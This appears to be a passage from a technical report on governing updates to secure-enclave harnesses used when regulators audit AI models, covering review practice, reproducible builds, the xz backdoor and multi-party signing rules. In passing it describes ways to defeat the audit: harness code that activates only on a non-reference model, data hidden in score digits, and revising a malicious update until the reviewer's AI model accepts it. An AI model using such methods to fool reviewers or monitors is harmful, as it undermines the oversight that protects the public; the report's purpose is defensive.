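Joint approval of the July file would probably not have prevented this, since a reviewer would have seen a well-formed rule. The fault was a mismatch between two parts of the software that had already passed every test. Running the file on one machine with the real sensor would have exposed it. CrowdStrike had stress-tested a sample of the new rule type but did not test each later rule the same way. Certification did not cover later rules either, because it used the rule files that were current at the time.

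CrowdStrike has since made the sensor check the length of the list before reading from it. It now tests every new rule, including with real conditions in each field, and releases rules to small groups of machines first.

An audit harness can have the same weakness. The two Inspect scorers gave full marks when the expected answer was empty, so a new answer key with a few empty entries would have raised the score without any change to the harness. Lighter rules for content are safe only if the harness rejects content in an unexpected format and its reviewers have tried to break it with strange inputs. Before the audit, the regulator should also run each new file through the approved harness on a public model, which it can do without involving the developer.

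In an audit, a crash would ruin one run, which the parties can repeat, whereas CrowdStrike's file crashed machines all over the world. But reading beyond the end of a list is more dangerous when decrypted weights are nearby in memory, because the harness might read part of them and copy it into the output. The exit limit would keep such a leak small.

### Approving kinds of change in advance

Medical regulation has a formal way to apply lighter rules to some changes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker of an AI-enabled device submit a predetermined change control plan together with the device. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the maker can carry out the changes it describes without a new application for each one. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) asks for three parts:

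- a description of the specific modifications that the maker plans;
- a protocol for developing, validating and introducing them, which covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures;
- an assessment of their benefits and risks.

The agency published the current version in August 2025 under the same title. The guidance is not binding and the plans are optional.

A plan covers only the changes it describes. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance also explains which modifications still require a new submission. According to Greenlight Guru's *FDA's Predetermined Change Control Plan*, the 2024 draft for devices in general requires each planned modification to be specific, verifiable by the maker, and consistent with the device's intended use. A plan that let the maker "improve the software" would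 therefore not meet these requirements. In its training slides, FDA treats an authorised plan as a characteristic of the device, which suggests that the maker can't rewrite it freely.

The update of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, shows how a plan works in practice. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated version had to meet the same targets the original had met for sensitivity (the share of sick patients it classifies correctly) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it classifies correctly). No patient's data could appear in both the training set and the test set. The protocol also required a comparison showing that the new version was no worse than the previous one for particular groups of patients.

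Few makers had used the option by 2024. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 28 of the 168 devices the agency authorised that year (16.7%) had a plan, and 15 of those 28 were in radiology. FDA issued its final guidance only in December 2024, so nearly all of these makers were working from a draft. The figure doesn't show whether the others found a plan too much work or had no changes to plan for.

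A regulator and a developer could agree on a similar plan for test content, such as one that lets the regulator replace up to 100 of the 500 questions in a multiple-choice test with new ones of the same format and subject. The regulator first runs the old and new versions on the same public model, and the change goes ahead if the scores differ by no more than three percentage points. If the model gets about half the answers right, swapping 100 questions for equally hard ones shifts the score by chance with a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so about 97% of harmless replacements would pass. Swapping in 100 very easy questions would raise the score by about ten points and fail the check.

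The limit would not catch a replacement that made the test two points easier, and five such replacements in a row could make it ten points easier. Fibresolve's protocol guards against this by comparing each version with both its predecessor and the original. The band for the comparison with the original would have to widen as more of the old questions disappear.

A medical device maker proposes changes to its own product, and FDA can ask to see whatever it needs. In an audit, the regulator changes the test, and the developer consents in advance without being able to see the changed version. An independent reader with access to the questions could confirm that each change falls within the plan, and the developer could check this itself once the regulator discloses retired questions. Changes outside the plan, or to the plan itself, would go back to joint approval.

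## Reviewing an update and detecting rubber-stamping

Any change to the harness, the base image or the scoring code needs a full review by both sides. The reviewers read the changes, rebuild the image, check third-party packages, run the old and new versions side by side, look for new ways data could leave the enclave, and record the reasons for their decision. Each step catches faults that the others miss, but a hurried reviewer can skip any of them and still sign. Rubber-stamping means signing without doing any check that could have led the reviewer to refuse.

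### Reading the changes

Reviewers should compare the new version with the last one both sides approved, which may be many releases back. Release notes are a poor substitute, as the Inspect version of 17 September showed.

Reading a diff works best for catching changes that look wrong in themselves, such as a deleted permission check or a new network connection. It works badly for faults that arise between two distant parts of a program, like the one behind the CrowdStrike failure, because the diff shows only the lines that changed. It hardly works at all for binary files such as compressed archives, because the diff tool can only report that the file is different.

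Ordinary code review has a weak record of catching serious faults. *The End of Code Review* (2026) cites research by Bacchelli and Bird, who found that reviewers mostly comment on style, small improvements and the author's intent. It also cites a study at Microsoft which concluded that reviews there "do not find bugs", meaning deep logic errors. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024) reports that only about 1% of review comments concern security. But most of these reviewers were reading colleagues' work and had little reason to suspect it. An audit reviewer who checks whether each change could move weights or questions out of the enclave may do better, though these studies did not test that.

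### Rebuilding the image

Reviewers can learn about the image from the source code only if the image was built from that source. Each side therefore compiles the reviewed source on its own machine and compares the resulting measurement with the other side's. A match rules out a hidden addition by either side's build system, but the source itself could still be harmful.

This only works if the build is reproducible, and most builds aren't. Solarin (2026), in *It's Not Just Timestamps*, sampled 2,000 public projects that include a recipe for a Docker image, a common format for packaged software. Only 1,123 of them built at all. Solarin built each of these twice and compared the hashes:

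| Outcome | Projects | Share of those that built |
|---|---|---|
| Identical without any adjustment | 30 | 2.7% |
| Identical after fixing timestamps in the build tool | 209 | 18.6% |
| Still different | 884 | 78.7% |

This gets worse over time. Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2026), in *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility*, tried to rebuild 5,298 images that had built successfully in 2023. Less than two years later, 72% still built, and none of the rebuilt images matched the hash of its original. In half of them, more than a third of the files had changed.

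Few of these projects aimed to be reproducible, and many of the causes of failure are mundane, such as installation logs, leftover caches and packages without a fixed version. In Solarin's example, one small image becomes reproducible after four changes to its recipe. Malka and colleagues are less optimistic about such fixes, because the recommended practices explained little of the variation in their data. They point instead to functional package managers, which build each package from fully specified inputs. The parties to an audit should choose tools that support reproducible builds before the first approval, and archive every package that goes into the image. Otherwise, nobody may be able to rebuild an approved version two years later.

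If the hashes differ every time because of a date in a log file, reviewers will learn to ignore mismatches, including those that matter. A mismatch should therefore block approval until someone has explained it.

Precompiled parts cause a related problem. *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves*, by the security company Trail of Bits, examines the platform that the Cambridge prototype used. An enclave image on that platform includes a small start-up program and a driver, both of which Amazon supplies already compiled. Trail of Bits compared the copies on a rented server, the copies in Amazon's public code repository, and copies it built from source. For each part, all three copies had different hashes. This doesn't prove tampering, but a reviewer must either investigate the differences or trust Amazon. Trail of Bits also found that Amazon's tool for describing an image file reads the file differently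 from the system that launches it, so the tool may report a measurement that the hardware would never produce. The company recommends building the image from source or getting the measurement from the launched enclave.

Google DeepMind's pilot could not have passed this step, because outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system.

### The xz Utils backdoor

The attack on xz Utils, a compression package included in most Linux systems, got past people who could read all of its public code. Someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing useful improvements in 2021 and gradually became a co-maintainer. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) describes how Jia Tan then hid the backdoor in two files added to the public repository in February 2024. The files looked like samples for testing the decompressor, one of them supposedly corrupt.

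The script that activated the hidden code was only in the release archive, which Jia Tan packaged and uploaded separately from the repository. Linux distributions built their packages from that archive. During the build, the script unpacked the hidden code from the test files and linked it into a library that the remote login program loads on some systems. Anyone with the attacker's private key could then run commands on those systems without logging in.

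Andres Freund, a software developer, found the xz backdoor because logins had become slow. Freund (2024) reports in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that a failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3.

A reviewer who read every line in the repository would have missed the script. Rebuilding from the release archive wouldn't have helped either, because two honest parties building from the same compromised archive get the same compromised program, with matching hashes. Malka (2025), in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, explains that archives often differ from their repositories because maintainers add generated files such as manuals, so a difference between the two doesn't by itself indicate tampering. Malka proposes building the program once from the archive and once from the repository, then comparing the results. The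 generated files should not change the finished program, but the backdoor would.

Both sides of an audit should build from the exact source they reviewed and refuse any hand-prepared archive. Evaluation libraries are full of data files, some compressed, where a backdoor would be easy to hide. *Build Code is Still Code* (2026) shows that building xz in isolated phases would have kept its backdoor out. An audit team could do much the same by removing test data from the build machine before compiling.

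The attackers also exploited people's willingness to approve. Jia Tan asked OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for testing open-source software with malformed inputs, to switch off a feature that the backdoor would later need. A program labelled the request ready to merge because it came from a recognised maintainer, and the project quickly approved it. Other accounts complained about slow releases and urged distributions to adopt the new version. A reviewer at a regulator could face the same pressure from a developer with a launch date.

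### Packages, test runs and exits

The third step covers the outside packages in the lock file. For each one that changed, the reviewer needs to know what changed and whether anyone trustworthy has read it. Lins and colleagues mention Cargo Vet, a tool that checks a project's packages against a set of audits from people the project trusts. It finds packages that nobody has examined, and it lets two institutions avoid both reading the same public package. It would have missed the xz backdoor if the auditors had read only the repository.

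Next, the reviewers run the old and new versions and compare their behavior. The cleanest test of a scorer is to have both versions mark the same 10,000 stored answers from a public model, so that any changed mark comes from the code. If the notes say that the update fixes the marking of answers with a full stop after the letter, every changed mark should be on such an answer, and an unexplained change is grounds for refusal. If no marks change, the update probably changes fewer than about 0.03% of marks on similar answers.

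Harness changes need a full run on a public reference model, with a record of running time and memory use, since an unexplained delay led to the discovery of the xz backdoor. A bridge run, which runs both versions on the audited model, serves a different purpose: keeping scores comparable. But a test run can't catch code that waits for particular conditions. The xz backdoor stayed inactive unless a particular program had started it in a particular way, and it seemed to detect some debugging tools. Malicious code in a harness could count the model's layers and activate only when the number differs from the reference model's.

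The fifth step is to list every file the enclave writes, every network connection it can open and every field in its output, before and after the update, and to require a reason for any addition. Reviewers can also fill mock weights and mock questions with distinctive strings and search the output for them. This catches debugging logs that leak data by accident, but not someone who deliberately hides data in the last digits of a score, so the limit on total output still matters.

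Writing down the reasons for an approval makes later checks possible, though it catches nothing at the time. The record should show who read which files, how long they took, and why they accepted anything unusual, in words that the official who signs can follow. *Designing for Secure Enclave Collaboration*, a designer's account of work at OpenMined, reports that people found interpreting and negotiating an enclave evaluation harder than the computing. One person's portfolio is weak evidence on its own, but it fits what happened in the 2024 pilot.

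### What happens to review under load

Inspection studies from past decades measured how reading speed affects the errors found. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) summarises several, including one by Russell from 1991. The last column multiplies Russell's figures together.

| Lines read per hour | Errors found per 100 lines | Errors found per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 3.7 | 5.6 |
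| 450 | 1.5 | 6.8 |
| 750 | 0.8 | 6.0 |

Reviewers who read five times as fast found 78% fewer errors per line, but still found about six errors an hour. The studies are old and mostly observational, and reviewers may read code faster when it has fewer errors.

*The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (2020) reports that in one organisation, developers who checked their own code at over 700 lines an hour found 14% of the defects, while colleagues who read at a little over 200 lines an hour found 68%. The readers also differed, so the whole gap can't be attributed to speed. People often read fast in practice. *Inspection and Test Process Integration Based on Explicit Test Prioritization Strategies* (2013) measured about 630 lines an hour in one project, though that count includes blank lines and the inspectors had checklists directing them to certain parts. Slow, formal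 reading can work well. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) cites the first published evaluation of inspection, at IBM in 1976, where inspection found 38 defects per thousand lines and unit tests found 8.

Reading speed makes the backlog calculation look worse. If rebuilding and signatures take four of the twelve hours per update, eight are left for reading, enough for 1,200 lines at 150 an hour. A reviewer with only six hours has two for reading and must read the same 1,200 lines at 600 an hour. On Russell's figures, that reviewer would find about 70% fewer errors. Prose takes longer to review than code. *A literature survey of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques* (2016) puts the best speed for inspecting documents at about one 300-word page an hour, so 3,000 words of grading instructions would take ten hours.

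The best recent evidence comes from a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there and their 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) from January 2024 to April 2026. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew to 1.5 times, so the average load per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer left a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

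The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. This resembles the steady six errors an hour in Russell's data. Careful attention stayed about constant, and the extra work went through without it.

The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones did not rise, which could mean the lost review was worth little. But He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many kinds of defect, and it would not reveal a deliberate backdoor, because nobody undoes one before finding it. Their review figures also come from one company's trend over time, without a comparison group.

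The pressure would have a different effect in an audit. The company could let changes through with no human review, but an enclave update gets no decryption keys without the required signatures. An overloaded audit team can't skip the approval, so it will tend to sign without reading. Audit reviewers also receive a few large updates a week rather than dozens of small ones, so the older inspection studies match their work more closely.

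### The regulator's side of the Boeing 737 MAX

Too little scrutiny of a change contributed to two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets authorised Boeing employees approve many parts of a new aircraft's certification on its behalf. The 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. Boeing's safety assessment described movements of up to 0.6 degrees. After flight tests in 2016, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, but key FAA officials kept working from the older description. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software in both crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people.

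An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. The US House transportation committee reported in September 2020 that a pilot in a simulator test had taken more than ten seconds to respond to the software and had called the result catastrophic. It found that Boeing employees with a duty to the FAA knew of the test, but none of them told the agency. The committee also cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of the employees in this role who responded had perceived undue pressure.

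The FAA's acting head defended the agency partly by telling the Senate in March 2019 that it would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do all the certification work itself. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training about the change to MCAS.

An enclave would prevent one part of this failure, because approval of the 0.6-degree version would not cover the 2.5-degree one. But attestation doesn't ensure that the person who signs the new version understands the change. A regulator with too few reviewers would rely on the developer's account of the update, as the FAA did.

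### Measuring whether reviewers look

Each side sees only the other's signature, so the two sides need to exchange some figures about their reviews.

Time per changed line is the easiest signal to collect. At 150 lines an hour, a reviewer spends 24 seconds on each line. Someone who approves a 3,000-line change after 20 minutes has spent 0.4 seconds a line, which is too fast to have read it. A long review time is weak evidence of careful reading, since a reviewer can leave the file open without looking at it.

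The refusal rate should include requests for changes, because most problems end with a correction rather than a formal rejection. If 5% of updates deserve refusal, a careful reviewer still has a 13% chance of approving 40 in a row. Over the 130 or so versions that Inspect would go through in a year, the chance drops to about 0.1%, so a year without an objection needs an explanation. There may be a good one, such as thorough checks on the author's side before each update goes out.

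Reviewers who know about either measure can game it by waiting longer or raising trivial objections. Planted faults are harder to game. A coordinator outside both review teams inserts a known fault into an update and checks whether the reviewers find it. The scoring faults in Inspect's changelog would make realistic examples. The reviewers should know that such tests happen but not when. They should send their decision to the coordinator and sign only after the coordinator has disclosed any planted fault, because otherwise the faulty version could reach the allowlist.

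A small number of planted defects gives only a rough estimate of a reviewer's detection rate. If a reviewer finds 4 out of 10, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 12% to 74%. Ten defects are still enough to tell strong reviewers from very weak ones. If reviewers must find at least five to pass, one who detects 80% of such faults fails only 0.6% of the time, and one who detects 20% passes about 3% of the time.

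Even a reviewer who catches all 30 planted defects could still have a true miss rate of about 10%, since a reviewer with that rate has a 4% chance of catching all 30 (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). Lowering that upper limit to 1% would take about 300 planted defects without a miss. With one planted defect in every tenth version, 130 versions a year give only 13 tests, so 30 would take more than two years.

These detection rates apply only to faults like the planted ones. A reviewer who spots every altered scoring rule might still miss an attack on the scale of the xz backdoor.

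### AI-assisted review

AI tools could relieve the shortage of reviewer hours. In *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025), language models summarised the differences between the compiled xz library before and after the attack, then judged whether the change was malicious. GPT-5 flagged the backdoor without seeing any release notes. It worked from the compiled program and not the repository, which addresses the weakness that xz exposed. GPT-5 also detected the backdoor from summaries written by the smaller GPT-5 mini, but GPT-5 mini judged the same summaries benign. The test covers one attack that GPT-5 may have read about in training, so the result is weak evidence that models would catch unknown attacks. Later models are probably better at this.

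*The End of Code Review* goes further and argues that coding agents make human inspection obsolete. The weak record of human reviewers supports using AI, but it doesn't show that AI tools catch what humans miss, particularly when the code's author is trying to fool them.

Evidence from scientific peer review suggests that AI reviewers can raise valid points that human reviewers miss. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which drew on 45 expert scientists, 81.8% of the points that only AI reviewers raised were correct. But two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two humans. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) surveyed participants in a trial at the AAAI-26 conference; 53.9% found the AI reviews useful, and 49.4% thought the reviews had overlooked points that a human would probably have caught.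 These findings may not carry over to audit code, which differs from scientific papers and is more likely to contain a deliberately hidden backdoor.

Joint approval depends on two parties reviewing the update independently. If both use the same AI model, they will tend to miss the same things, and the second signature adds little. The regulator should also avoid a model made by the developer it is auditing. An author who knows which model the reviewer uses can privately revise a malicious update until the model accepts it, so the regulator should keep its choice of model and instructions secret.

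The other risk is that automated review replaces part of human review, as it did at the company He and colleagues studied. An audit team could guard against this by having its reviewers write down their findings before they see the AI tool's list. The tool is also much easier to test than a person, because it can work through 300 planted defects in a short time. If it finds them all, the upper limit on its miss rate for defects of that kind falls to about 1%.

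## Setting the rules for who must sign

Careful review protects an audit only if an unreviewed update can't run. Co-signing is meant to block such updates by accepting a new version only when the developer's side and the regulator's side have both signed it. Each signer holds a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The two institutions have to agree on who holds keys, how many signatures a version needs and what happens when one side refuses to sign.

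Enclave services do not seem to have a ready-made scheme for this. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) describes one as future work. Both parties would separately approve a new version, release their keys once the new enclave had passed its checks, and end the old enclave's authorisation without cutting off requests in progress. Other kinds of software already have the components such a scheme would need.

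### Counting signatures

A threshold rule accepts a version once *k* of *n* key holders have signed. For an audit, a plain count is not enough. If each side holds three keys and any three of the six signatures are sufficient, the developer can approve its own update. Requiring four of six guarantees at least one signature from each side, but the developer then needs to bribe only one key holder at the regulator. Requiring two of three from each side also takes four signatures, but the developer would have to bribe two.

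The CA/Browser Forum, which sets rules for the certificates that identify websites, counts votes by side in this way. Its members are companies that issue certificates and companies whose software relies on them, such as browser makers. In a ballot on its bylaws, CA/Browser Forum (2019) required at least one vote in favour from each group and participation by more than half the active members. Each group therefore has a veto, but no single company does. A regulator that uses one harness for five developers could adopt a similar rule, so that one developer could not block an update for the other four.

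Signers can each add their own signature to a list, or they can jointly produce a single signature. *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (2026) uses a list for robots that install a new skill only after the manufacturer, the customer and a regulator have all signed it. Schemes such as FROST produce one short signature, but the signers have to generate the key together and cooperate each time they sign. The list suits an audit better because it shows who signed. The program that checks the list has to count distinct keys, not signatures, or one person could meet a threshold of two by signing twice.

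### What a signature asserts

A signature proves only that someone applied a key to a file, so the file has to state what the signer vouches for. Unlike "I agree to version 14," the statement "I compiled this source on our own machine and got this measurement" is a claim that anyone with the source can test, and a signer who got it wrong would have to explain why. That claim also takes more work to make. *They don't care about this* (2026), a study of whether enclave software can be rebuilt, notes that checking source code and compiling it takes time and more expertise than most end users have.

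A signer could still copy the other side's measurement without building anything. To prevent this, each side can first send a hash of its measurement combined with a secret random number, and reveal the measurement and the number only after both hashes have arrived. This works only if the update's author has sent the source and not the finished image, because anyone with the image can compute the measurement from it.

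Stronger statements take more review time. If two people on each side each do a full 12-hour review, a team with 25 hours a week can approve about one update a week instead of two. Each side could instead have one signer state that they read the code and the other state that they rebuilt it. But then only one person on each side would have read the code, and a dishonest reader could let a harmful change through.

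### Voting on a new version in CCF

CCF, Microsoft's software for jointly governed services, has a complete procedure for joint approval. Each organisation is a member with its own signing key. The members also agree on a constitution, a short program that lists the actions members may propose and determines when a proposal has enough votes. Howard, Alder and colleagues (2023), in *Confidential Consortium Framework*, describe the design, and Microsoft's *Proposing and Voting for a Proposal* gives the steps:

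1. A member signs and submits a proposal, for example to add a new measurement to the trusted list. The service checks that the proposal is well formed and marks it as open. Submitting it does not count as a vote.
2. Each member can vote once by signing a ballot. The ballot is itself a small program that reads the proposal and returns yes or no, so it can be conditional. One of Microsoft's examples accepts a renewed certificate only if it is valid for at most 365 days.
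3. Whenever a ballot arrives, the service runs all the ballots again and applies the constitution's counting rule.
4. Once there are enough votes, the service carries out the proposal, and enclaves running the new version may join.

In Microsoft's worked example, one member of three votes yes, another votes no, and the proposal passes when the third votes yes. The proposer can withdraw a proposal while it is open.

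Two safeguards would be useful in an audit. Microsoft supplies a ballot template that votes yes only if the proposal's contents match those the member reviewed, which prevents a last-minute substitution. A proposal can also name the service it is meant for, so nobody can reuse it elsewhere. A regulator that audits several developers needs this protection, because one developer's approval shouldn't count for another's audit.

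The default rule is a strict majority, so if the only members are a developer and a regulator, both have to agree. If they add a neutral third member, any two can outvote the other, and the developer could lose control over what runs beside its weights.

Microsoft also publishes a sample constitution in which a single vote against a proposal rejects it. But the sample accepts a proposal as soon as a majority has voted and nobody has voted against it, and according to Microsoft's *Common Governance Operations*, it then takes effect immediately. With three members, two quick votes in favour would put a new version into use before the third member had voted. An audit should therefore require a yes from each side, so that a slow reviewer keeps the chance to object.

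The rules also need protection against being changed or bypassed. CCF's members can amend the constitution by vote, under the rules then in force. If amending it takes fewer votes than approving a harness, members with enough votes to amend it can first lower the number needed for approval and then approve the harness. One sample constitution lets the organisation running the servers approve new code alone, which makes security patches quick. Microsoft's *Governance* warns that this organisation could use a code update to get around the constitution's other limits. In an audit, an organisation with sole control of the base image could do the same.

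### Roles and expiry dates in The Update Framework

The Update Framework (TUF) is an open specification for protecting software updates against tampering. It splits authority among roles, each with its own keys and signature threshold. A role can delegate some of its files to another role. The last column of the table lists possible uses for these roles in an audit.

| Role | What it signs | Possible use in an audit |
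|---|---|---|
| Root | The keys and thresholds of the top-level roles | Senior staff of both institutions, with keys kept offline |
| Targets | The hash and size of each trusted file | Reviewers from both sides, for the harness and the base image |
| Delegated targets | The files that the targets role has assigned to it | The regulator alone, for questions within agreed limits |
| Snapshot | The version numbers of all the current lists | Both sides, so that nobody can combine an old harness with new scoring code |
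| Timestamp | The hash of the latest snapshot | An automatic service that signs often |

This fits the classes of change well, but a TUF threshold counts signatures from a role's keys, regardless of which institution holds them. An audit would need two roles, one for each side, with both required to sign. One of TUF's enhancement proposals covers delegation to several roles together, but the specification doesn't list it among the proposals it follows. An audit team would have to check whether its software supports this kind of delegation.

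Replacing the root keys, for example when a regulator's reviewer leaves, requires signatures from enough existing key holders to meet the old threshold and from enough of the new set to meet the new one. The first requirement prevents new staff from appointing themselves, and the second shows that the new set can sign.

Signature thresholds can also differ by purpose. *fioctl keys tuf updates set-threshold* documents a tool that requires two signatures by default for production releases but always one for test builds. A regulator could likewise test a harness on a public model with a single signature, as long as neither side's software accepts the test key when real weights or questions are involved.

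TUF differs most from CCF in how approvals end. Every signed TUF file has an expiry date, after which the software must refuse to trust it. The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata* explains that this is how outdated files get noticed. CCF's sample action for trusting a new measurement records no end date. This difference matters a great deal when the two sides disagree, because an old version stays trusted under CCF until someone acts to stop it, but expires under TUF unless someone acts to keep it.

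### How many key holders

Suppose each side has one key holder who is unavailable 5% of the time because of illness, travel or leave. Both are available 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the time, so an update has to wait 9.75% of the time. If each side instead has three key holders and needs any two to sign, a side cannot sign only when at least two are away, which has a probability of 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.725%. The chance that at least one side cannot sign is 1 − 0.99275², or about 1.4%.

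The table adds other rules and a rough estimate of the chance that a thief gets enough keys to sign for one side, assuming a 2% chance per year of obtaining any given key. It considers one side because a dishonest developer already has its own signatures and would need only the other side's.

| Signatures needed on each side | Update has to wait | Enough keys stolen from one side in a year |
|---|---|---|
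| 1 of 1 | 9.75% | 2% |
| 1 of 2 | 0.5% | 4% |
| 2 of 2 | 18.5% | 0.04% |
| 2 of 3 | 1.4% | 0.12% |
| 3 of 3 | 26.5% | 0.0008% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.2% | 0.008% |

Adding key holders without requiring more signatures increases the risk of theft. Going from two of two keys to two of three triples the risk, because a thief then has three pairs to choose from. Requiring two of three is still far safer than relying on a single key.

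A larger set of key holders also gives more people access to what the reviewers know. If each key holder has a 2% chance per year of being compromised by theft, bribery or threats, the chance that at least one is compromised rises from about 4% with two holders to 11% with six. Under a two-of-three rule, one compromised key holder can't approve or block an update alone, but may know about an unfixed flaw in the harness or, on the regulator's side, may have seen the secret questions.

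All these figures assume that absences and thefts are independent. If each institution also closes 2% of the time, for holidays or a budget dispute, the 1.4% becomes about 5.3%, and extra key holders barely help. One break-in could compromise three keys if they are on laptops managed by the same IT department. A director can pressure three subordinates almost as easily as one, so at least one key holder should report to someone else.

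Batching updates makes waiting less of a problem. Single key holders would delay about 13 of 130 separate updates a year. If updates were instead batched every four weeks, they would delay about one batch a year, probably by only a few days.

Losing a key for good is worse. Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* reports that the International Association for Cryptologic Research had to void its 2025 election because one of its three trustees had lost his key. Decrypting the result required all three trustees, so that no two could collude to read the votes. According to Turner, writing for the news site Digit, the association is switching to a two-of-three rule and giving trustees clearer written procedures. CCF has the same weakness. Howard and colleagues note that governance stops if too many members lose their keys, so nobody could approve replacement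 keys either. An audit agreement should say in advance how the parties replace a lost key.

### When one side refuses

Even a well-designed signing rule leaves each side with a practical veto, because each holds the decryption key to its own asset. A developer that dislikes the new harness can withhold the key to its weights. A rule that gives the regulator's version priority therefore has to rest on a law or contract that penalizes refusal. Alternatively, the developer could hand its key in advance to a service that follows the joint rule. *Dstack* (2025) describes such a service, which checks each version against approvals recorded on a public blockchain.

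The agreement still needs a default for when the two sides can't agree, and each default gives someone a reason to refuse.

| Default | Who gains from refusing | What could happen |
|---|---|---|
| The old version stands | The side that prefers the old test, usually the developer | The developer keeps a short limit on answer length that cuts off dangerous answers |
| The audit lapses | The side that needs the audit less | The regulator demands intrusive access if the developer can't sell without an audit; the developer escapes scrutiny if audits are voluntary |
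| The regulator's version runs | The regulator | The regulator adds an export of the model's activations and ignores objections |
| A third party decides | Whichever side the third party favours | Both sides take every dispute to the third party |

With expiry dates, a refusal to sign can hurt both sides. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes expiry dates for the rules on AI chips that would enforce international agreements. All the approving states have to sign each change to the rules, and each version expires, for example after three months. A majority of the states can extend the current version, so no single state can make the rules lapse by refusing to sign.

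Extending the current version by majority vote works for a group of states but not for two parties. A majority of two is two, so the side refusing to approve a new version would also have to agree to the extension. A two-party audit would need a third signer who can extend the current version for a limited time but cannot approve a new one.

The same proposal points out that unanimity lets the approver most tolerant of risk set the level of risk for everyone. In an audit, that approver is likely to be the developer, which wants to pass. If every change needs the developer's consent, the test can become only as hard as the developer will accept.

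The default should probably depend on what the dispute is about. If the regulator runs a harness that leaks the weights, nobody can take them back. If it runs a weak test for another month, it can correct the test and audit the model again, though the model may be on sale by then. So the old version should stay in use until any secrecy objection is resolved, and objections about the test's difficulty should go quickly to a third party for a decision. Developers would then have an incentive to present every complaint as a secrecy concern, so the third party would first have to decide which kind of objection it is.

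**Deadlines.** A deadline stops a party from blocking an update by not responding, but the rules must also define how to treat a missed deadline. If silence counts as consent, an overloaded team approves whatever it fails to read. With a backlog like the one worked out earlier, a two-week deadline would let almost everything through unread. Silence should count as refusal and send the matter to the third party.

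Debian, a volunteer project that produces a version of Linux, has detailed voting rules in its constitution (version 1.8). Votes last two weeks, which the project leader can change by up to a week. The leader has a casting vote, and every ballot has the default option "None of the above". When members challenge a decision and put it on hold, an immediate vote settles whether the decision stands until the full vote. An audit agreement could also separate the interim decision from the final one, because the parties need to decide within days which harness runs this month but can take longer to argue over which test is better.

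**A neutral third signer.** The third signer needs to be able to read the code and have permission to see secret test content, and it should not depend on the developer or the regulator for money. Few organisations meet these conditions, and a safety institute from another country might be the closest. If it had to sign every update under the same two-of-three rule, updates would wait about 2.2% of the time instead of 1.4%, and it would need as many reviewer hours as the others. Involving it only in disputes would take less reviewer time. The developer and the regulator should choose it before any dispute arises, since afterwards each will judge the candidates by how they are likely to rule.

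Either side could appeal the third party's decision to a court or panel, but the appeal will usually take longer than the audit. In disputes about scoring, the enclave could run both versions of the scoring code and encrypt both results, so that neither side sees a score until the appeal is over. This stops the parties from choosing a version based on its score. Both sides would first have to agree that neither version can leak anything.

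### Captured signers

A captured signer approves what someone else wants. At the regulator, a reviewer who hopes for a job at the developer could sign a weaker test. At the developer, a thief could pay an engineer to approve a harness that copies out the weights.

Thresholds protect against a few captured signers. *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* explains that under a *k*-of-*n* rule, an attacker has to compromise at least *k* different signers, but if the attacker controls all of them, no signing scheme helps without an outside check. Adding key holders within an institution makes no difference when the whole institution is captured, for instance because a government wants its national champion to pass.

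The parties can limit what signers may approve. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests requiring fewer signatures to change a setting within a fixed range than to replace the whole system. In an audit, raising the limit on what can leave the enclave could require an extra signature from outside both institutions. The paper also considers permanently ruling out some kinds of update, though this would make the system less flexible. A permanent ban on exporting raw weights would be reasonable, since no evaluation needs to export them.

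Public records help people discover capture afterwards. CCF stores proposals and votes in plain text, and Microsoft's *Overview of Azure Managed Confidential Consortium Framework* says that third parties can verify its signed receipts offline. An investigator could use such a record to find an approval that came too fast for anyone to have read the change, and then find every audit that used that version. The record should include refusals too, because a list of approved versions would not show that a developer had rejected every change that makes the test harder. CCF helps with this by keeping withdrawn proposals visible.

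But a record can't stop the first run of a harness that leaks, and it doesn't show whether anyone was bribed or threatened. It also doesn't let outsiders judge a change to secret questions.

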